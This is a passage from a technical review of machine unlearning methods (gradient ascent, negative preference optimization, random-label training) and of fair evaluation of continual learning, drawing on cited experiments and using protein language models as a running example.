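After six steps the model almost never predicts A, yet every further step adds about 2 to the loss. Nearly all the probability that A lost went to B, which was already the second choice. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) refers to a "squeezing effect" and warns that apparent forgetting may redistribute probability rather than remove knowledge.

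A real network cannot adjust the logits for one text alone, because the same weights also determine the logits for many other texts. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that gradient ascent in simple feed-forward networks can make the final layer's weights and gradients grow without bound.

### What the current-data term can and cannot prevent

The first term of the objective opposes ascent when it raises the loss on current data, and more strongly as the damage grows. This often keeps the shared weights near a point where the two terms balance. But the forget loss can rise without limit, so the combined objective may have no minimum. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a change that raises the current loss by 1 still lowers the objective if it raises the forget loss by more than 100. Some weight changes also barely affect the loss on current data, so the first term does little to oppose them, even though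 they may damage skills that the current data do not exercise.

In the experiments in *Stable Forgetting*, the weights grew excessively even with a term for retained data. In *UNO* (2025), the aim was to make a model that generates handwritten digits forget the digit 1. After 49 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, both pure ascent and ascent combined with descent had removed every digit. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) limits the instability by taking smaller steps on the forget set than on retained data, which has much the same purpose as a small $\gamma$.

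### Correct outputs, but information left in the weights

Patil and colleagues take both gradient ascent and random-label learning from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), which used them as baselines for its own method of adding noise to selected weights. Golatkar and colleagues trained small image classifiers, then tried to make them forget either a whole class or 100 images from one class. They judged success by comparison with a network retrained without those images. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

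| | Original | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class: error on the forget set | 0% | 100% | 100% | 88.1% |
| Whole class: test error | 14.4% | 21.1% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| 100 images: error on the forget set | 0% | 19.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 images: test error | 14.4% | 14.6% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

Both methods produced roughly the right outputs when the target was a whole class, but neither changed a single answer when the target was 100 images. The retrained network got only 19.3% of those images wrong because it could still recognize most of them from similar images, so successful unlearning does not require the highest possible error.

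Golatkar and colleagues then trained the networks on the forgotten data again. After either method, the network returned to perfect accuracy much faster than one that had never seen the data, so its weights must have kept much of the information. Random labels also left the network's predictions for the forgotten images close to chance, unlike those of a network that had never seen them, and an attacker could use this difference to identify the images.

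### Early success on language models

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied pure gradient ascent to GPT-Neo models. They chose 200-token passages that the models had memorized and removed them 32 at a time. They stopped when, on two measures, the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. One measure, memorization accuracy, is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct.

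| Parameters | Memorization accuracy | Average on nine classification tasks | Average on four dialogue tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model's performance fell very little. The size of the drop also depended on the type of text. Ten passes of gradient ascent over eight passages lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average classification score by 0.4 points when the passages were Enron emails and by 4.5 points when they were from patents.

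Removing 128 passages at once substantially damaged performance at every model size. When Jang and colleagues split the same passages into four groups of 32 and removed the groups one at a time, performance hardly changed. Forgotten groups stayed forgotten, and later groups took less training to remove than the first. This would help with a data stream, where removals arrive over time.

This did not hold for a different family of models. Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, removed ten successive groups of 32 passages from OPT-2.7B. Gradient ascent alone lowered the model's average classification accuracy by more than 18 points and its dialogue score from 13.7 to 0.47. Both measures reached their lowest levels after two groups. With an added term that kept the model's predictions on other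 text close to the original ones, accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the dialogue score by 7.1.

The same researchers found that gradient ascent on a single group barely harmed GPT-Neo, as Jang and colleagues had reported, but harmed OPT more. They suspect this difference arose because GPT-Neo's training data came from one collection with many duplicates. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and added other sources, which is closer to how developers prepare data for most language models.

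### Catastrophic collapse and negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the failure on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget some of them. Under gradient ascent, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model briefly became more like a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, then rapidly less like it, and soon produced gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, the best result came at the sixth training step, but the best stopping time varied between tasks without any clear pattern.

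Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the update as an example becomes less likely. If the original model gave an answer probability $P_{\text{old}}$ and the current model gives it $P$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{P}{P_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = W\,\nabla \ln P, \qquad W = \frac{2P^{\beta}}{P^{\beta}+P_{\text{old}}^{\beta}}$$

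Gradient ascent minimizes $\ln P$, so its gradient is $\nabla \ln P$, which differs from NPO's only by the factor $W$. At the start, $P = P_{\text{old}}$ and $W = 1$, so the two methods take the same first step. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ would be 0.69, 0.11 and 0.003 at the probabilities token A had after two, four and six steps in the example above. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would still be 0.68 at the six-step probability. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

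NPO slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. For a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. With NPO, going from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore moves the weights about as far as going from 10 to 100.

When forgetting 10% of TOFU, NPO with a term for retained data was the only method that produced a model close to the retrained one while preserving most of the original model's general performance. Raising the weight of this term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, perhaps because the term preserved sentence structure while the model lost the specific facts. Forgetting got worse again at a weight of 5.

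### Repeated unlearning

A model that follows a data stream has to forget repeatedly. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) split part of TOFU into five unlearning requests, each covering four authors, and applied them in turn to Phi-1.5, a small language model. The table shows the model's general performance, which was 0.524 before the first request.

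| Method | After one request | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with retained data | 0.477 | 0.349 | 0.081 |
| NPO, with retained data | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.184 |
| NPO, with a penalty on changed predictions | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.279 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.453 |

Part of the decline comes from damage accumulating across requests. The rest comes from what Wuerkaixi and colleagues call cascading degradation. When two requests cover similar data, removing the first set makes the model partly forget the second before its removal is requested. Applying the full procedure to the second set then pushes the model too far. Jang and colleagues had seen the same carry-over and counted it as an advantage because later groups needed less training, but it helps only if the developer stops earlier each time.

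ALKN, the paper's own method, avoids gradient ascent. It trains a copy of the model to fit the forget set more closely, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. It also uses weaker targets for text that the model has already partly forgotten, and is designed to change different weights for each removal request.

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested many more requests, 300 in total, covering personal, copyrighted and harmful text, all of it synthetic. Its two main scores compare the model with one that never trained on the forget set. A score of 1 means the models match, and forgetting too little or too much lowers the score. The table shows results after the last request, including accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

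| Method | Llama-3-8B: forget set | Retained data | GSM8K | Qwen3-14B: forget set | Retained data | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent, with retained data | 0.55 | 0.48 | 47.1% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 69.3% |
| Random labels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0% |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 57.9% |
| NPO, with a penalty on changed predictions | 0.59 | 0.60 | 53.0% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 73.1% |
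| ALKN | 0.60 | 0.62 | 57.1% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 74.7% |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 57.0% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 74.3% |
| Never trained on the forget set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 58.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84.8% |

Gradient ascent alone destroyed the Llama model by the 60th request and the Qwen model between the 120th and the 180th. Adding retained data restored much of the models' general ability, but the results were erratic. On Llama, the combination scored 0.01 on the forget set after 60 requests and 0.55 after 300. FIT, the method Xu and colleagues propose, skips redundant parts of each request, chooses a gentler algorithm when the model is more sensitive to the text, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers.

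Methods that protect retained knowledge can also forget less. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests SimNPO, a variant of NPO, on four successive requests to forget news articles. With SimNPO alone, the model's score on retained knowledge fell by 37%. Adding a term that separates the internal representations of forgotten and retained text reduced this drop to 3%. However, the forgetting score with the added term fell from 0.84 to 0.60 over the four requests, while with SimNPO alone it rose from 0.56 to 1.00.

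In unlearning research, gradient ascent on its own now serves mainly as a baseline that other methods beat. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* gives a general reason: the effect of an example depends on everything the model learned before and after it, so a few gradient ascent steps at the end cannot reverse the original training.

These experiments are harsher than a data stream because each treats unlearning as a separate phase with little or no other training, whereas a developer updating a model can mix a small ascent term into a long run on the new release. But they are also easier in that TOFU and the benchmark by Xu and colleagues test facts the model learned in recent fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may be harder to remove.

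### When withdrawn examples resemble retained ones

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that similarity between the forget set and the retained data is a central cause of these failures. The clearest case is a forget set chosen at random. A model retrained without it should do about as well on those examples as on any other unseen data. They show that if $n$ is the size of the forget set, the chance that the two accuracies differ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

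$$2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 examples in the forget set, the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. A method that drives accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy is therefore moving the model away from the retrained one. In tests on image classifiers, most gradient ascent runs either barely changed the network or broke it, with or without descent on retained data. For a simple classifier, combining ascent with descent on retained data can provably produce a model further from the retrained model than the original was.

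In a data stream, the danger depends on how many near copies are withdrawn at once. Suppose the current release has 100 million sequences of equal length, the forget set has one million, and $\gamma = 0.01$. Because each loss is an average over its own dataset, current and withdrawn sequences each have a weight of one in 100 million. If ten withdrawn sequences and one retained sequence share a stretch of amino acids, the objective pushes the model away from that stretch ten times as strongly as it pulls it towards it. The model then becomes worse at predicting a sequence that is still in the database. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the two forces would cancel. UniProt's planned removal of near-duplicates would create many cases like this.

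Ordinary language has the same problem, because every private or copyrighted passage also contains common words. Xu and colleagues argue that repeated requests with overlapping text drive the probabilities of the shared words towards zero. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, found that NPO can fail this way too, with general performance on one TOFU task falling from 0.76 to 0.11. They tried limiting the loss to the unwanted words, such as an author's birthplace. They identified these words either by asking ChatGPT or by masking each word and treating it as general if a small language model could predict it from context. Performance still fell by 74%, and the loss on the general words rose even though the objective didn't target them. Training on the general words at the same time kept their loss low and slowed the decline.

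### Choosing the weight and knowing when to stop

A cautious first value for $\gamma$ is one that gives each withdrawn example less influence than a current one. With datasets of $N_{\text{current}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ examples of similar length, this means

$$\gamma < \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{current}}}$$

and the developer should divide the limit by the typical number of withdrawn near copies per retained example. A small $\gamma$ gives no protection in pure gradient ascent with AdamW, because this optimizer rescales its steps and so largely cancels any constant factor in the loss. The developer then has to lower the learning rate or take fewer steps.

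The stopping point should be the loss on similar examples that the model has never seen. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that examples unlearn at different rates, so a limit for each example is safer than one for the whole set. A simple version replaces the forget loss with

$$\min\big(L_{\text{forget}}(x),\, L_{\text{limit}}\big)$$

for each example $x$. The gradient of this term is zero once the example reaches the limit, and the whole objective can no longer fall below $-\gamma L_{\text{limit}}$. For a protein model, guessing evenly among 20 amino acids gives a loss of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, so any higher limit would train the model to be confidently wrong. The developer should also measure the forget loss before starting, since earlier removals may already have brought some examples to the limit.

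Loss is a better guide here than memorization accuracy, which counts a token as forgotten as soon as it drops to second place. In the three-token example, this happens after two steps, when token A still has a probability of 35%. Lee, Rim and colleagues propose using the average probability of the correct tokens instead. When they trained models until this measure reached the level of unseen text, the models reproduced less of the original passages than models trained until the older measures signaled a stop.

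To detect damage to similar data, the developer can sample withdrawn examples, find the closest retained example to each, and track the loss on those neighbours against that of a model given the same update without the ascent term. If the neighbours' loss is higher with ascent, $\gamma$ is too large or the forget set contains too many duplicates. The developer can remove any example from the forget set that has a very close match in the current release.

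The developer can use the same pair of models to test whether ascent removed any information, by training a copy of each on the forget set and comparing how quickly the copies learn it. If the copy from the ascent run learns it as fast as the other, ascent changed the model's outputs but left the information in its weights.

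## Random labels: replacing the answers for withdrawn data

Random-label learning trains the model to guess evenly among all possible tokens on withdrawn data. Once the model does this, the training stops pushing it further, whereas gradient ascent pushes the model away from the data without giving it a target.

### The procedure

Patil and colleagues use random labels alongside ordinary training on each new protein release. Their model learns by filling in hidden amino acids, so each step works as follows:

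1. Draw one batch from the current release and one from the forget set.
2. Hide some of the amino acids in both batches.
3. Compute the ordinary loss on the current batch.
4. For each hidden amino acid in the forget batch, draw an answer uniformly from the vocabulary and compute the loss against that answer.
5. Multiply the forget batch's loss by a small weight $\gamma$, add it to the ordinary loss, and update the model.

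A model that predicts the next token needs no hidden positions, because every token in the forget batch can receive a random target. In both cases the input is the real sequence, and only the answers change. The objective is

$$J(w) = L_{\text{current}}(w) + \gamma\, L_{\text{random}}(w)$$

### What the model learns from random answers

A single random answer teaches the model nothing useful, but the average over many draws is a clear instruction. If the model gives token $j$ probability $p_j$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the expected loss is

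$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j}\ln p_j = \ln V + \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P)$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution and $P$ is the model's. The loss is therefore lowest when the two match, at $\ln V$. Its gradient for each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \frac{1}{V}$$

Training therefore lowers the logit of any token with a probability above $1/V$ and raises the others. At the uniform distribution the gradient vanishes.

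With 20 equally likely amino acids, the minimum is $\ln 20$, or 2.996 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a perplexity of 20. The table compares the average change in the true amino acid's logit after one step of size 1.

| Probability of the true amino acid | Gradient ascent | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.76 |
| 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | +0.04 |

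Training on random labels has the most effect while the model still gives the original answer a high probability, and it raises that probability again if it falls below chance. Gradient ascent has the least effect when the probability is high, and it keeps lowering the probability even below chance. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that gradient ascent does not guarantee a more uncertain model.

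The fixed target also limits the harm when withdrawn and retained sequences overlap. Suppose they share a stretch of amino acids, and the random targets have $r$ times as much total weight on it as the correct ones. The loss is lowest when the model gives the true amino acid a probability of

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{1 + r/V}{1 + r}$$

With ten withdrawn near copies for one retained sequence and $\gamma = 0.01$, as in the earlier gradient ascent example, $r$ is 10 and the probability settles at 0.14. With $\gamma = 0.001$ it settles at 0.53. Gradient ascent with $r = 10$ would keep driving it towards zero. The same formula describes label smoothing, a common defence against overconfidence that mixes a uniform share into each correct answer. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 30% share among three classes,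 which turns a target of (1, 0, 0) into (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Here the uniform share is $r/(1+r)$, or 91% when $r$ is 10, which is far stronger than ordinary smoothing.

A network that guesses evenly on every sequence also minimizes the random-label loss, so reaching that minimum does not protect the rest of the model. Only the loss on current data discourages guessing evenly on everything. Training on random labels ruined both language models that Xu and colleagues tested.

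### Why an even guess is the wrong target

A model trained without a withdrawn example would still predict it better than chance. The classifier that Golatkar and colleagues retrained without 100 CIFAR-10 images still classified most of them correctly, whereas uniform random guessing would have got 90% wrong. A protein model can also learn from related sequences, and even a model that used only amino acid frequencies would do slightly better than uniform guessing. Withdrawn sequences with a perplexity of 20, the level of uniform guessing, would stand out clearly from other unseen sequences, which have a perplexity of about 5.4.

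An even guess is more extreme in language, where giving equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens results in a loss of 11.8 and produces gibberish. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined a Llama 2 model that had never seen the authors in TOFU's forget set. Its answers about them still scored 0.41 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answers, probably because many answers repeat words from the question.

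Yuan and colleagues nevertheless recommend the uniform target. They argue that nobody can predict how a large retrained model would behave, and that copying its behaviour may be undesirable anyway. GPT-4o classified 74% of the Llama 2 model's answers about the unseen authors as hallucinations.

One experiment tested the uniform target on knowledge from pretraining by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 20 real people. All the methods in the table also trained on questions about other people. One method trained the model to refuse questions about the forgotten people, and another added a loss term to stop it from refusing other questions.

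| Method | Score on other people | Forgetting score | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.30 | 56.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.90 | 36.8% |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.68 | 39.1% |
| Uniform target | 0.49 | 0.93 | 52.9% |
| Refusals | 0.00 | 0.82 | 49.3% |
| Refusals, with protection for other answers | 0.53 | 0.82 | 49.9% |

The uniform target removed the most knowledge of the withdrawn data and lowered general benchmark scores the least. It also continued to work when the researchers removed 90% of TOFU in nine successive requests. But the forgetting score rises as answers have less in common with the correct ones, so a model that guesses uniformly scores well whether or not it resembles one that never saw the data.

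These results may not carry over to random labels, because Yuan and colleagues minimize $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, U)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P)$. Both losses are lowest when $P$ is uniform, but their gradients differ greatly on text the model has memorized. If a protein model gives the true amino acid a probability of 0.9981 and each of the others 0.0001, a gradient step of size 1 on random labels lowers the true amino acid's logit by 0.95, while the same step on Yuan and colleagues' loss lowers it by only 0.02.

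### Random draws and exact targets

*Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026) compared random labels with two other targets on CIFAR-10, an exact uniform distribution and the network's average prediction on held-out images. The table shows the average gap to a retrained network, in percentage points, over four measures: error on the forget set, accuracy on retained images, test accuracy, and the success of an attack that guesses which images were in the training data.

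| Share of images to forget | Gradient ascent | Random labels | Uniform target | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.9 | 18.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 49.2 | 25.0 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

Random labels average out to the uniform target, so the target cannot explain the large difference between the two methods. Accuracy on retained images varied widely across the random-label runs, with a standard deviation of about 25 points when forgetting 10%, which suggests that some runs collapsed. The uniform method used the same form of KL divergence as Yuan and colleagues and adjusted its updates to avoid conflict between forgetting and retention. Without that adjustment, its gaps were still only 3.2 and 10.7, so the randomness of the labels or the form of the loss probably matters.

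A developer can remove the noise by averaging the loss over all possible tokens instead of drawing one at random. This adds almost no work because the model has already computed every probability. With random draws, each step raises the drawn amino acid's logit by 0.95 even when the model already predicts the uniform distribution, and these changes cancel only on average.

On CIFAR-10, the average prediction over many held-out images is close to the uniform distribution, because each class has the same number of images. *PURGE* (2026) uses the average prediction on retained data and describes it as more realistic than the uniform distribution. For proteins, such an average would reflect how common each amino acid is overall but ignore the rest of the sequence.

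### Targets that preserve more knowledge

*Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) lowers the correct token's probability to $1/V$ and keeps the others in their current proportions. Suppose a protein model assigns probability 0.60 to the correct amino acid, 0.30 to one alternative, and a total of 0.10 to the remaining 18. The new target assigns 0.05 to the correct amino acid, 0.71 to the alternative and 0.24 to the rest, so it preserves what the model has learned about which alternatives are likely.

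On BBC news articles, this method caused more forgetting than the full uniform target while retaining a similar amount of knowledge. Its predictions on the forgotten articles were also closer to a retrained model's than NPO's were. But it treats every token alike, so it suppresses common words that any model would predict. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) avoids this by raising uncertainty only on tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) adds noise to the model's internal representation of the subject's name and builds a target from the resulting predictions. This makes the facts less likely while keeping unrelated words likely.

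Another option is to stop before the model reaches the uniform distribution. *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy $H(P)$ of each prediction only until it reaches a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the maximum:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \max\big(0,\; \tau \ln V - H(P)\big)$$

For a protein model, a developer could choose $\tau$ to match the model's uncertainty on unseen sequences. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, a perplexity of 5.4 corresponds to an average entropy of $\ln 5.4 \approx 1.69$, which is 56% of $\ln 20$, the maximum for 20 amino acids.

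When data arrives in a stream, the developer could also use an older checkpoint's predictions as the target. A checkpoint saved before the withdrawn sequence entered the database was not trained on it. None of these studies tried this, and an old checkpoint may be a weaker model overall.

### Fixed labels and plausible substitutes

The minimum loss of $\ln V$ depends on drawing new answers each time. If the developer draws one answer per position and keeps it, a model that trains on the forget set repeatedly can memorize those answers, so the loss can fall to zero and the model becomes confidently wrong. With $M$ different fixed answers per position, used equally often, the minimum is $\ln M$.

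Some versions exclude the correct answer from the draw, as in *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026). The loss is then lowest when the model gives the true answer zero probability, so the method again trains the model to do worse than chance. With only two possible answers, the model learns the wrong one.

Random tokens make little sense as replies to open questions, so researchers working with chatbots often replace the whole answer. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) assigns random options to multiple-choice questions and polite refusals to free-text ones. Refusals can spread to questions that the model should still answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains a model to answer "No idea" and reports refusals or repeated refusal words in 4.2% of answers to neighbouring questions. The rate was 0.5%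 for questions about space missions but 9.0% for those close to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland.

In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) instead generate plausible false answers and train the model to prefer them to the original. They found that several alternatives per question led to better forgetting than one, because the model became uncertain rather than learning a single false answer. After the model was trained to forget 10% of TOFU, 86% of its answers about the forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question, compared with 20% under NPO.

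More recent evidence is less favourable. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3 forget real public figures. They then divided the accuracy lost on retained knowledge by the accuracy lost on the forget set. This ratio was 0.28 for gradient ascent, 0.33 for NPO, 0.61 for the method of Mekala and colleagues, and 1.30 for direct training on false passages.

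Ye and colleagues attribute much of the damage to contradictions between the false passages. For example, Stephen King might be born in Beijing in one passage and in Tokyo in another. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages produced opposing gradients, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones. Inconsistent substitutes may therefore create useful uncertainty about the forgotten fact while disrupting weights that other facts depend on. Making the substitutes consistent reduced the damage but took extra work. Training on falsehoods also made the model generate more fabricated claims about unrelated subjects.

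*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also argues against substitutes on the grounds that a made-up answer misleads users more than open uncertainty does. For a protein database, plausible substitutes would be realistic sequences that do not exist, and the model would learn them as if they were real. It is better to train the model to be uncertain there, although targeting the uniform distribution would make it too uncertain.

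### Random labels as a remedy, as damage and as a test

Lee and colleagues found that training on noisy labels could ruin an image classifier's later generalization. This doesn't necessarily conflict with using random labels to replace the answers for withdrawn data, because the two uses differ in almost every respect. Researchers also use random labels to test plasticity in experiments.

| | Unlearning | Noisy first round | Plasticity test |
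|---|---|---|---|
| Data with random labels | Withdrawn records | Up to half of the images in the first round | Every example |
| Labels | New at every step | Fixed | Fixed within a round, then redrawn |
| Strength | A small weight beside correct data | The same weight as correct labels | Full weight |
| Timing | Updates after the first release | Before training on clean labels | Round after round |
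| What happens | The model becomes less certain about withdrawn data | The network memorizes errors | The network tries to fit each new set |

Patil and colleagues' search selected a weight of about 0.0018, so a withdrawn token counted roughly 1/570 as much as a current one in the same step. The image classifiers were also trained on the same wrong answers on every pass and could memorize them, which isn't possible when the labels change at every step.

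Timing probably matters too. Golatkar and colleagues worked only with pretrained networks, and they cite evidence that small disturbances early in training can greatly change the final solution. The choice of data also matters. Noise on withdrawn records does little harm if the model no longer needs them, but the noisy images belonged to the same classes that the network later had to recognize.

No experiment here varied strength, timing and data separately, so it is unclear which matters most. Training on random labels could still damage the model if the random-label loss has a large weight, the labels are fixed, or the forget set contains many near copies of current data. A developer can check for this damage by tracking the loss on neighbouring sequences, as with gradient ascent.

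In the plasticity test, a researcher gives the same images new random labels in each round and measures how well the network fits them. Every round is equally hard, and earlier labels do not help, so a decline means the network has become worse at fitting new data. The test measures only trainability, because random labels have no pattern that could carry over to unseen images. Patil and colleagues add that such abrupt changes are often unrealistic, and a network that passes the test may still learn poorly from a real new release.

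## How to compare methods fairly on a stream of data

Random labels test trainability cleanly, but developers have to choose a method for real releases. A fair comparison gives every method the same data, compute and tuning, because an advantage in any of these can be mistaken for an advantage of the method.

### Four baselines

Suppose a laboratory has received five yearly protein releases and can afford 100,000 training steps a year. To judge a new method, it should compare the result with four other models:

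- **Sequential training** shows whether the method adds anything to ordinary training.
- **Joint training** on all five releases shows how much the model loses, or gains, by seeing the data in order.
- **A fresh model with the budget of one update** trains on the newest release for 100,000 steps. It shows whether last year's weights are a better starting point than random ones.
- **A fresh model with the cumulative budget** trains on the newest release for 500,000 steps. It shows whether longer training alone explains the continual model's advantage.

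The perplexities in this example are invented.

| Model | Training data | Total steps | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | Five releases in turn | 500,000 | 5.9 |
| Sequential training | Five releases in turn | 500,000 | 6.2 |
| Joint training | Five releases together | 500,000 | 6.0 |
| Fresh model, one update's budget | Newest release | 100,000 | 6.5 |
| Fresh model, cumulative budget | Newest release | 500,000 | 5.7 |

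The new method beats the first three baselines and loses to the last. A paper that left out the last row could report that continual learning beats starting over by 9%, though half of that improvement comes from sequential training.

The fresh model with the cumulative budget is not always the better choice, since this year it takes five times as many steps as an update. A laboratory that trained such a model every year would use 1.5 million steps over the five years, three times as many as the continual model. If the laboratory needs only one model at the end of the five years, both methods take the same number of steps and the fresh model is better.

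Patil and colleagues run all four baselines on their protein stream. Their cumulative budget for the fourth year is 370,000 steps, which excludes the 10,000 decay steps that their schedule discards after each earlier update.

### Equal compute

When old data are available, plain replay should be a baseline too. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) compared more elaborate methods with plain replay, which draws each batch from all the stored data. They used a pretrained image classifier and gave every method the same compute for each part of the stream. Distillation also has to run the old model, so it got two-thirds as many training steps as replay. Methods that search for informative examples got half as many.

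None of these methods consistently beat simple replay. The table compares its average accuracy with that of distillation.

| Stream | Simple replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new classes in random order | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet, new classes in sequence | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Landmark photos in order of upload | 35.7% | 26.4% |

On the landmark photos, raising the budget from 40 to 400 steps for each part of the stream cut the final gap from 11.4 points to 3.9. Distillation therefore did worse largely because it had too few steps. The two-thirds rule may also have allowed it slightly too few. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, which would make three-quarters fairer. With the standard budget of 100 steps, distillation would then have had 75 steps instead of 67, which is unlikely to close a gap of nine points.

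Extra compute cannot explain every failure, because corrections to the classifier's final layer add almost no compute and still did not consistently beat simple replay. These experiments did not include shrink and perturb or hare and tortoise, which also need little extra compute. The results do not favour sequential training either, because a model trained only on the newest images forgot the original ImageNet classes.

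Li and colleagues trained each method on the same number of tokens from their web stream but did not adjust for extra compute. Since EWC took about 30% longer per run, it would have trained on only about 77% as many tokens with equal compute.

### Tuning on the early part of the stream

Researchers commonly train on the whole stream with many combinations of settings, then report the combination that did best at the end. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) argues that this breaks the rule that a continual learner visits each task once and in sequence. A developer cannot tune this way because most of the stream does not exist yet.

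Such tuning can also make a method look better than it is. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tuned image classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another with the same number of tasks. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and averaged the results over five class orders. On the tuning data, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as the original papers had reported. On the new data, the recent methods FOSTER and MEMO fell behind several older ones, and BEEF, also recent, failed to train with some random seeds.

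A developer may have no second stream that resembles the real one, but can tune on the early part of the real stream:

1. Set aside the first few releases for tuning, with validation data from each.
2. Try the same number of settings for every method and every baseline.
3. Fix the settings.
4. Train on the remaining releases, and report results only for those.

*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a similar protocol, which allows many passes over the first part of the stream and only one over the second. Trying the same number of settings for each method matters because a method with more attempts has more chances of a lucky result.

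Tuning early in the stream often lowers accuracy only slightly. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of tuning on four image datasets. On average, tuning on the first task alone gave accuracy within one percentage point of tuning on the whole stream. With ten tasks and 90 combinations of settings, tuning on the first task also takes about 100 rounds of training instead of about 900.

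However, individual results differ widely from the average. On CORe50, a set of object images, the replay method DER++ scored 51.9% and ESMER scored 45.1% after tuning on the whole stream. Tuning on the first task reversed their ranking, with DER++ at 46.1% and ESMER at 47.1%. Lee, Hellan and colleagues warn that tuning on the first task will fail if that task is a poor guide to later ones. They did not see this consistently on the usual benchmarks, and they call for more realistic streams.

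Failures are clearer in reinforcement learning. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tuned agents on the first 1% or 20% of a run and then fixed the settings. In a game of catching falling objects, they changed the agent's view slightly every 10,000 steps. Tuning on the first 100,000 of ten million steps led to a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate chosen by tuning on the full run. With that rate, the agent learned quickly, then got much worse. Longer tuning periods led to better performance.

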